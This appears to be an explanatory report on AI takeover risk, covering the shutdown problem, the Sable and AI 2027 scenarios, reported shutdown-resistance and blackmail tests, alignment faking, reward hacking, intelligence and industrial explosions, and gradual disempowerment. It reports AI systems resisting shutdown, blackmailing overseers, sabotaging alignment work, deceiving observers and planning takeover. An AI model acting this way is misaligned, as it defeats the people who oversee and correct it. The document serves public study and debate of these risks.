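*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proof of a theorem about shutdown. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will press an agent's off button, and the agent can reduce this to 10 per cent by tampering. If the agent prefers what happens when it keeps running, tampering makes that outcome more likely. The proof assumes that the agent is otherwise indifferent to having tampered. Thorstad questions whether designers must build agents that way. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when asked.

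Designers could try to train the same sort of obedience into a machine, but Thorstad finds that the proposed technical solutions make the agent perform considerably worse. Cohen (2026) concludes in *The loss of control of AI* that agents trained to maximise reward have an incentive to take control of it, and that the remedies also appear unavoidably to reduce the agents' ability. If only one company adopted such a remedy, it would fall behind, so Cohen thinks international coordination will be necessary.

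### Winning a conflict

Electronic switches work far faster than neurons. A machine that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would do nearly three years' thinking in a day. It could also copy itself in minutes, while a person takes about twenty years to reach adulthood. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to one between a cavalry regiment of 1825 and a modern army.

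A machine with no body could get people to act for it by paying, deceiving or blackmailing them. AI Frontiers mentions Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X, which came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency after it asked for money to hire a server. A machine that started by acting through people might later take over robots and factories.

The usual objection is that intelligence is not the same as power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that most human power comes from tools and institutions, not individual brains. However clever an AI is, it can use only the access it has, and people can restrict that access, monitor its use, and require the AI to prove itself on small matters before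 they trust it with large ones.

Kraus applies the same reasoning to the book's three-chapter story in which an AI named Sable conquers the world. Sable steals a copy of its own weights, so better security at the company might have stopped it. It gains access to biological laboratories, which could also have been more careful. Cheap AI monitors could have read its messages and reasoning for signs of a plot. Thinking faster would not necessarily let it invent things faster, because somebody would still have to grow the cells and test the materials. The authors reply that a superintelligence would simulate most experiments, learn far more from existing data and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus grants that the gains could be large but doubts they would make new weapons easy to invent, especially for a system only moderately better than people.

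Other AI systems might also oppose a superintelligence. There could be billions of capable agents by the time anyone builds one, and Bostrom acknowledged that rivals would complicate his predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the machines to side with one another. The cooperation among the Hugging Face agents makes collusion more believable, but they all came from one company. It is unclear whether systems with different makers and purposes would also cooperate.

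AI Frontiers recounts a comparison between superintelligence and Stockfish, a chess program. People can predict that Stockfish will beat a human without being able to predict its moves. The comparison assumes that the two sides start with equal pieces. Stockfish would lose to any competent player if it began with only a king and pawns. A newly built superintelligence might begin with very little, since people would own the computers, the power stations and the armies.

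A superintelligence might not have to take those pieces by force, because people have good reasons to hand them over. A company or government that refused to use capable AI would fall behind those that used it, and Christiano told his audience in Toronto that holding back carries risks too. Narayanan and Kapoor's restrictions would work well if everyone followed them, but in July 2026 OpenAI failed to contain even the agents it was testing.

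### Nanomachines as the weapon

In the book's story, Sable starts a pandemic, improves itself into a true superintelligence and then invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. It uses them to cover the Earth in power plants and solar panels. The fears of superintelligence and of runaway replicators merge here, because the superintelligence builds the replicators.

Yudkowsky sketched a faster version in a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin*. An AI emails DNA sequences to a company that turns them into proteins, and persuades somebody to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a crude factory, which builds better ones. These produce diamond-like "bacteria" that resemble Freitas's grey dust, living on sunlight and air and drifting around the world, but the AI has designed them to enter people's bodies and kill everyone at the same moment.

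Some of the reasons for doubting grey goo are weaker if a superintelligence builds the replicators. Drexler saw no incentive for anyone to make a free-living replicator, but a hostile AI might have both the incentive and the skill. It could also supply its replicators with purified chemicals until it had enough of them, so they would not need to be able to digest a forest. Freitas's limit on waste heat would hardly matter, because machines designed only to kill people would weigh far less in total than machines that consumed the biosphere.

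Smalley's objection, by contrast, concerns chemistry. If mechanical arms can perform only a very small number of reactions, greater intelligence will not increase that number, though it might help someone find unexpected uses for those reactions. No experiment has settled whether the arms are this limited. The takeover story therefore depends on a technology that may be impossible, and readers cannot tell from the story how likely it is.

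If such machines are impossible, a superintelligent AI would lack its quickest route to physical power. If it killed everyone early, it would soon run out of electricity and spare parts. It would first have to build robots, mines and chip factories, or get people to build them. That would probably take years and be hard to hide, giving people more chances to notice and interfere. The AI would also have a reason to keep people alive and working, at least for a while, which makes disempowerment more likely than sudden extinction.

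The danger would remain even without nanomachines, because an AI could use other weapons. Sable causes its pandemic before it builds microscopic factories. An AI might also build a living replicator, such as a mirror bacterium, to which Smalley's doubts do not apply.

Russell argues that people could not list a superintelligence's methods in advance, since any list would leave out the methods that only it had thought of. Bostrom similarly wrote that such a system might exploit physical effects nobody has discovered. This is a good reason not to feel safe after ruling out one weapon, but it is not evidence that another exists. Used without limit, the same reasoning would imply that a superintelligence could do anything, and no finding in chemistry or biology could count against that conclusion.

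### Whether humans would die

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to treat humans much as humans treat orangutans, whose forests people clear because they want the land, not out of ill will. If the system covered the planet with power plants, it would kill everyone even if that was not its goal. It might also remove people deliberately, because they could try to switch it off or build a rival. Bostrom wrote that humans might be threats to such a system and are certainly physical resources.

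Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that an AI that wants power would therefore want human extinction. States seek power, but they do not usually destroy every competitor, partly because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI trained on human writing and rewarded for helpfulness might also end up with a little concern for people.

A superintelligence that cared even a little about humans might spare them if it had the resources of the whole solar system. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a spacefaring AI would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. But the AI would start on Earth, which in the early years would be its only source of material and the only place with anyone who could stop it.

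If the superintelligence's concern for people were strong enough, humans would survive, but only with its permission. That would be disempowerment, which is still an existential catastrophe. Rejecting the fifth step therefore weakens the claim that everyone dies, but the first four steps would still lead to disempowerment.

### One attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment researchers will not be able to learn from failure as engineers usually do. Researchers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but at some point they must apply them to a system strong enough to do so. If the methods fail on that system, nobody will be left to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this step to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth.

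Kraus replies that the argument gives no reason why the break should be so clean. If each generation of AI is only somewhat more capable than the last, researchers can use it to help align the next. A system almost able to take over might try and fail, and people would learn from that. The worry is most serious if ability jumps suddenly, as human ability outran that of chimpanzees after our ancestors' brains grew several times larger. Whether AI will develop that way is an open question.

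He also finds the world around Sable implausibly inattentive. Sable can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, but its makers run no real safety tests. When spies detect its cyberattacks, they blame human hackers, and nobody suspects AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. In reality, lost jobs, scams and accidents would probably alarm people long before a superintelligence existed. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity is not good at responding to shocks.

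OpenAI's conduct in 2026 offers evidence for both sides. In September, according to the Wall Street Journal, the company shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Sable's makers never took such a step. But by November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* reported. OpenAI acted on a warning sign, but the delay lasted about two months at most, and outsiders can't easily judge whether the company had corrected the fault well enough by then.

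### Evidence from systems that exist

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

In a larger experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers said that the instruction took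 priority over all others.

Thorstad thinks these results are poor evidence of a coming catastrophe. The tests used a single harmless task, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. A team at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models and found that they stopped resisting when the team explained how to allow the shutdown. The models also stopped resisting when they learned that a more capable system was about to replace them, even though a machine with a survival instinct ought to resist most in that situation.

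The worry remains even if the models were only trying to finish the maths. Omohundro's robot resists being switched off for the same sort of reason, because its goal is to play chess and it could not do so while off. A clear explanation was enough to stop the models' behaviour, which is more reassuring.

Anthropic has published some encouraging material. In August 2026 it released a paper on automated researchers that mitigate alignment failures, which bears on Kraus's hope that AI will help to make later AI safe. It has also rated the misalignment risk from its model Claude Opus 5.5 as low, but this is the company's judgement of its own product and covers one model, which is not a superintelligence.

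Tests like these can show that a behaviour is possible, so the older claim that machines would never deceive anyone or resist being switched off unless somebody programmed them to is no longer tenable. Tests can also show whether a remedy works on the models tested. It is much harder to show that a dangerous behaviour is absent. If a model behaves well in a thousand independent trials, the results rule out failure rates above about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The model could still fail about three thousand times in a million decisions.

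That calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model can't distinguish the two. In 2024, an Anthropic model imitated the behaviour its developers wanted when it believed they were observing it, and kept its old behaviour when it believed they were not. A superintelligence would presumably be better at recognising a test. It would also be able to take over, which no present system can do, so its makers could not observe in advance how it behaves when takeover is possible. To predict this, they need a theory of why models behave as they do, and so far they have only parts of one.

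### Christiano's lecture

On 9 November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He was giving the first of that year's Hinton Lectures. The transcript is in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026).

The warning drew attention because of Christiano's background. He helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He now runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he said he was speaking only for himself. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military.

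His argument starts with how companies train their models. Training rewards high scores, so it produces systems that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When trainers penalise the cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. In his view, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents were not trying to seize complete control and did not habitually treat people as obstacles to overcome.

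Those two things account for most of the difference between an incident and a catastrophe, and the instrumental convergence argument concerns whether more capable agents will acquire them. Christiano's comparison helps identify what to look for, but he did not claim that current systems have both. Speaking to reporters a month earlier, he described the harms so far as very small in scale, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, but thought that much more powerful systems trained in similar ways might do irreversible harm.

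He acknowledged that no quantitative model exists and no set of past cases applies, so any figure is an opinion. His own was "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and as easily as they could. He hopes that they won't, and expects the actual chance to be lower, though still exceptionally high. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15 per cent, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because only the coin flip assumes the fastest possible development.

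Infobae also cites the technology site Gizmodo's remark that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, although Gizmodo thought it would be cynical to consider only that. Christiano's centre is working on a theoretical alternative in case present alignment methods fail, but he puts its chance of success closer to 10 per cent than to 50.

He is less certain of disaster than Yudkowsky and Soares. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover or soon afterwards, but he does not say that everyone would. He regards the loss of self-government as terrible even if nobody died. He calls the available fixes promising but partial. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt all work that could lead to superintelligence, but he thinks companies should probably slow down now and use the time to build the security and oversight they would need to stop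 later.

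## AI 2027: self-improving AI and robots that build robots

A superintelligence without nanomachines would depend on people to run its power stations and make its chips until it had robots and factories to replace them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which an AI goes from writing code to running an industry staffed by robots in under two years, and kills everyone less than two years later.

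AI 2027 is a scenario that combines two kinds of runaway growth: an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems, and an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a research group. He and his co-authors began with the world of early 2025, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and started over many times before they had a version they found plausible.

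### From automated coding to superintelligence

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and uses each of its models to speed up the research that produces the next. AI 2027 measures this speed-up with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company learns as much about better algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. AI 2027 estimates that better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress and more computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

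| Date in the scenario | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 copies do most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI systems dominate AI research | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

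In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up thirty times. Research becomes only four times as fast, because coding is just part of the job. If a project spends a quarter of its time waiting for experiments to run, it can't become more than four times as fast, however fast the coding is.

OpenBrain gets past this limit by choosing better experiments. By September, Agent-4 picks them better than any human researcher, and 300,000 copies of it run at about fifty times human thinking speed. Together they make a year of algorithmic progress every week, and superintelligence arrives in December.

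Meanwhile, Chinese spies have stolen Agent-2, and OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. Agent-4 has come to care about succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and it treats its makers' rules as annoying constraints. It secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

OpenBrain's safety team becomes suspicious of Agent-4. When the team adds random noise to the model, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as though it had been using part of its ability to sabotage them. Other tests suggest it often thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. Each sign could have an innocent explanation. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

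### The two endings

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which earns the trust of politicians and generals by giving excellent advice. Agent-5 could probably attempt a coup by the end of 2027, but it waits because people might still manage to shut it down.

In AI 2027, a misaligned American AI persuades the American military during 2028 that China is building terrifying weapons, and China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing about the United States. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI systems plan the factories and the usual regulations don't apply. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AI systems with a shared successor, but it serves the goals of the two misaligned systems. In mid-2030, when humans have become an obstacle to further building,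 the successor kills them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

AI 2027 says December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. Disempowerment, as this report uses the term, comes about two and a half years before extinction, and most people spend that time richer and healthier than ever.

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, then questions the copies separately. They contradict one another, giving the company enough evidence to shut the model down. It builds a replacement, Safer-1, that reasons in readable English. Safer-1 makes research only twenty times faster, whereas Agent-4 had reached seventy times. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the American government gives it the computing power of its five main American rivals,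 which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

A superintelligence that obeys its makers arrives in April 2028. It makes a deal with China's misaligned AI, which betrays its masters for a share of the resources of space. By 2030 nearly everyone is comfortable, but a committee of ten to twenty people controls the AI.

In AI 2027, humanity needs a lot of luck to survive. The safety team must catch Agent-4, and the authors think it very plausible that a real team would not. The government must also be willing and able to merge competing companies. The authors wrote the extinction ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation to them. They then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. They don't recommend either course.

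The dates in *AI 2027* are uncertain. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors thought it plausible that the advance from automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the story, could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. They wrote in the web version that the scenario showed roughly the single likeliest timing, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but he thought it was worth working through specific events even if each one was unlikely.

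### Good's argument and the condition it needs

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

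Good showed why improvement might continue, but not why it would accelerate. Each machine is a better designer than the last, but it also faces a harder problem, because its predecessors have already found the easier improvements. Whether improvement accelerates depends on which effect is larger.

According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, AI self-improvement could sustain itself if doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the same number of chips, at least doubled the algorithms' quality. The same chips could then do twice as much research, which would produce another doubling, and so on until something else limited progress.

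Suppose AI systems do all the research using a fixed number of chips, and their ability is measured by how much research they do in a day. Let r be the number of times their ability doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1.5, the total must grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59, for ability to double once, so each doubling takes 1.59 times as much research as the one before. But the systems now do twice as much research per day, so it takes only 0.79 times as long. If r is 0.75, each doubling takes 2.52 times as much research as the one before, and 1.26 times as long.

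The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of ability | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 15 months | 12 months | 9.5 months |
| Third | 19 months | 12 months | 7.6 months |
| Fourth | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fifth | 30 months | 12 months | 4.8 months |
| All five | 8 years 4 months | 5 years | 3 years 4 months |

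The gap then widens quickly. Ten doublings, which make the systems about a thousand times as able, take some 35 years if r is 0.75 and less than four and a half years if r is 1.5. In the second case the formula implies infinitely many doublings within five years. That can't happen, so some limit the formula leaves out must eventually stop the growth.

According to 80,000 Hours, estimates based on past algorithmic research suggest that r could be below one but has a good chance of being above it. People did that research while the supply of chips was growing fast, so the estimates may not apply to machines working with a fixed supply. In September 2026, Cunningham and co-authors judged the feedback "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself. It could become stronger later, because people still do much of the research that this calculation treats as automated.

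Measurements of how much AI helps today are patchy. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites two with opposite results. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source programmers took longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, whose median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed. The two groups did different work with different tools, and people can misjudge their own speed. Even if coding speed did double, research as a whole would speed up much less. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes twice as fast, the project becomes only a third faster.

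### Whether the improvements would run out

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objected to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself into superintelligence, partly because good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had shown in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

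The same figures can also support the case for an explosion. Chip density doubled about twenty times over those four decades, while the 18-fold increase in researchers amounts to a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with almost five doublings of density. Ideas became much harder to find, but r was still far above one. Chipmakers were also spending more on factories and equipment, so research doesn't explain all of the gain, and AI algorithms may not follow the same pattern. Still, the growing difficulty of finding ideas would rule out an explosion only if it increased faster than the researchers improved.

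Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, gained rating points at a roughly constant rate. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Neither measure shows how much faster a cleverer machine would do research, which the argument depends on.

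His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that experiments limit research, so in their scenario hundreds of thousands of superhuman workers speed it up only fiftyfold. But they also assume that a machine with excellent judgement could learn fifty times as much from a similar supply of chips. No human researcher has had such an advantage over colleagues with the same equipment, so there is little evidence for or against this assumption.

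"AI 2027" acknowledges that faster research uses up the useful ideas sooner. In its example, if human scientists would reach severe diminishing returns after five to ten years, research a hundred times as fast would reach them in 18 to 37 days. The same arithmetic applies to its timetable. If each multiplier in the table of stages held until the next one began, the nine months from March to December 2027 would contain about 17 years of ordinary algorithmic progress. If only ten years' worth of good ideas remained, they would run out in October, when OpenBrain had an AI better than any human at AI research but not yet a superintelligence. After that, progress would depend on how fast people could make more chips.

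### A factory that copies itself

An AI needs physical industry to get more chips or to do without people. At a summer workshop in 1980, NASA studied how such an industry might build itself. The workshop's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describes a "seed" factory weighing about 100 tonnes, which a spacecraft would land on the Moon. It would run on sunlight, mine the lunar soil and build a copy of itself in about a year. If every copy did the same, there would be about a thousand factories after ten years.

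Von Neumann had assumed a reservoir of ready-made parts, but the lunar factory would have to make its own. Engineers call this problem closure. A factory that makes steel beams but not ball bearings can't copy itself unless somebody sends it ball bearings, and a machine to make the bearings would need parts of its own. The NASA participants expected to keep importing a few light items that are difficult to make, such as microelectronics. If these made up 5 per cent of each copy, a thousand new factories would need about 5,000 tonnes of parts from Earth, and the factories could multiply only as fast as rockets delivered them.

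Closure is easier for an economy than for a single factory. Together, the world's mines, mills and workshops already make everything they use except human labour. If machines could supply that labour, the entire economy would become a self-replicator.

The physicist Damon Binder argues in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that sufficiently capable AI would bring this about. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He reasons that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, which is also a remote job. He says current systems are not close to this and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

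Binder then estimated how fast such an economy could grow. He used economists' input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to work out how quickly industries could reproduce their own equipment if labour were free. He found that the economy would double about once a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, according to *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview that the research institute Forethought published in July 2026. The human economy doubles about every twenty years.

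Kokotajlo and colleagues reached a similar figure by a rougher method. They calculated that Tesla's Shanghai plant produces about 1.5 million tonnes of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tonnes, so it makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is weak evidence because the plant makes cars, not car factories, and assembles them from materials and components produced by other companies' mines, steelworks and chip plants. Binder's method is better because it counts the suppliers.

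Faster doubling is conceivable. Some plants and insects double their numbers in weeks, and Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine artificial algae that double twice a day and cover the oceans in two months. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for a doubling time of one week. They divide the industrial explosion into three phases: AI systems direct human workers, then machines replicate without human help, and finally factories build things atom by atom. The last phase needs the sort of technology that Drexler and Smalley argued about, which annual doubling does not require.

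A million robots become about a billion after ten doublings, which takes ten years if they double every year, ten months if every month, and ten weeks if every week. Yearly doubling would leave time for several elections and years of public debate, but with weekly doubling the robots could outnumber the people in most countries before a legislature had finished its hearings.

The extinction ending of AI 2027 needs faster growth than the scenario's own figures provide. AI 2027 estimates that growth speeds up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, which implies a doubling time of between seven and eight months. If there were ten million robots at the end of 2028, there would be fewer than 40 million in early 2030, or about one for every 200 people. By then, robots in the story have filled the economic zones and large parts of the ocean, and it is hard to see how so few could have done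 so. Growth would have to become much faster during 2029, or the takeover would have to come some years later.

### What would slow the robots down

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines the physical limits on making robots. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output was doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière distrust that trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, was doubling only about every eight years.

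The world also made about 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. That is about four million robots a month, four times the rate in *AI 2027*, so the scenario's figure matters only if the robots can do skilled work.

Production of humanoid robots is limited most by the supply of reducers, sets of gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical design needs six reducers of one kind, and the world makes about three million of those a year. If all of them went into humanoids, factories could build 500,000 a year. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful by comparison.

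Building a new factory takes six to nine months in the quickest Chinese projects and at least two years in most Western ones, though a Western company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Monthly doubling won't be possible until somebody learns to build factories much faster.

Denain and Rivière then asked how many humanoids the world could make if demand suddenly became almost unlimited at the end of 2027. They think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. In *AI 2027*, factories reach a rate of 12 million units a year by the end of 2028, two years earlier. That figure includes vehicles and factory machines as well as humanoids, so it is not strictly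 comparable with their estimates.

The estimates also rest on different assumptions. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help build robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that a million superintelligences direct every supplier and talk each worker through every task. They compare this with the Second World War, when American car plants switched to making aircraft and tanks, and guess that superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times as fast. During the war, American output of fighter planes went from growing by a quarter each year to nearly tripling each year. This shows that industry can change course quickly, but Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that the factor of five is very uncertain.

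Metal supply would not limit the number of robots early on. A billion humanoids weighing 60 kg each would contain 60 million tonnes of material, about 3 per cent of the steel the world makes in a year. After five more doublings, the robots would contain about as much material as a full year's steel output. Forethought reports Binder's view that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the robots to open new mines, including on the seabed.

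Production of advanced chips would be harder to expand. Denain and Rivière note that makers of reducers work to tolerances of micrometres and don't need clean rooms, whereas chipmakers work in nanometres. In *AI 2027*, a single Taiwanese company still makes more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips in August 2027. Every capable robot needs its own processor or a connection to one, and the AI that directs the robots needs millions more.

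Energy sets a more distant limit. By Freitas's figures, the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface carries about 17,500 times the power that humanity generates. If energy use doubled every year along with the economy, the robots would need all of that sunlight in about 14 years. Other power sources would not help for long, because the planet would overheat after about 12 doublings. Growth could then continue only in space, where the robots in the story go.

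These limits affect how long an industrial explosion takes more than whether it could threaten people. None of them stops growth before there are billions of robots, and an AI could do without human workers well before that. Annual doubling would give people years to see the factories spreading and decide to stop them, while Freitas's replicators might give them only hours.

People might not want to stop them, because the factories in the story make their owners rich and each government fears the other's. According to Forethought, Binder argues that competition makes it hard for countries to stick with slow growth. A country that started with 1 per cent of the world's output and doubled its own output every year would produce more than all the others combined after seven years, if they grew at 3 per cent a year. Its rivals would have to join in, persuade it to stop, or accept that it could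 soon build a bigger army than theirs.

All of this describes what could happen if machines replaced human labour. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder on the EA Forum objected that Binder had shown an industrial explosion was possible but said very little about how likely it was. The objection is fair, and applies to annual doubling as much as to weekly doubling. Input-output tables can't show whether capable robots will arrive soon or whether voters will accept the mines.

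### How the forecasts have held up

*AI 2027* makes dated predictions, some of them numerical, and in early 2026 its authors graded those for 2025. Overall, the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Measure | Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
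| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

AI's contribution to research was one of the measures that fell behind the prediction. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, rather than because the help had grown slowly since. The grader also said that revenue had since moved further ahead of the prediction and that valuation was about on track.

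The score for coding depends on which AI 2027 prediction is used. METR measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. On that measure, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical forecast from AI 2027's original model. It was only 0.66 times as fast as in the published graph, but that graph contained an error that made the predicted rise too steep.

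A reader's comment on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* questions whether either figure is strong evidence about self-improvement, because software engineering involves much more than completing separate tasks. Another comment points out that nobody has a measure of alignment that could be graded the same way. The grades therefore cover AI's capabilities and revenue, but not its alignment, which determines whether anyone survives in the scenario.

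AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and its takeoff begins 21 months later. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would start in late 2027 and lead to superintelligence in mid-2029. The AI Futures Project also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down, so it moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At that time, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2029 for fully automated coding and about a year later for superintelligence. Lifland's was the early 2030s for fully automated coding and about two years later for superintelligence.

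The narrower lead may matter more than the slower pace. In the story, OpenBrain can pause because its American rivals are months behind and the government takes over their computers. If several companies are within two months of one another, the first to pause falls behind almost immediately, and no single committee can decide for all of them.

The predictions for the end of 2026 are more demanding: annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company, with AI making its algorithmic research 1.9 times as fast. The research speedup bears most directly on whether AI has begun to improve itself, but it is also the hardest to measure. The AI Futures Project expected that even when all the results were known, nobody would be able to say with much confidence whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

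## Losing control without a takeover

In *AI 2027*, a committee decides humanity's fate by six votes to four. People might also lose control of their future through millions of ordinary decisions to let AI do a job because it does the job better or costs less. The manifesto passage that Joy quoted in 2000 described something like this. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the idea into a full argument in *Position*. They call the process gradual disempowerment, and it doesn't require any AI to rebel.

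Economies, states and cultures have always depended on people's work, taxes, military service and attention. This has given institutions a reason to look after people's interests. If AI can provide the same things more cheaply, that reason weakens.

David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, applied this to politics in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He said that Western states had treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and because economies grew fastest when people were free and could own property.

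History supports this only in part. Slave owners needed the people they enslaved but treated them brutally, so being needed does not guarantee decent treatment. States also pay pensions to people who will never work again. But pensioners vote, and the workers who fund them expect to grow old, so pensions don't show how a state would treat a population with hardly any workers.

### How people stop being needed

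CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* illustrates the economic part of the argument with a company that makes hammers. Its owner likes the staff and would rather keep them, but a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and AI agents that run the office. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the owner must replace the staff or go out of business.

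Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture by an OpenAI employee speaking in a personal capacity, imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and decide where to invest. If people only slowed the business down, its managers and owners would have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If this happened throughout the economy, markets might serve the demands of machines as much as those of people.

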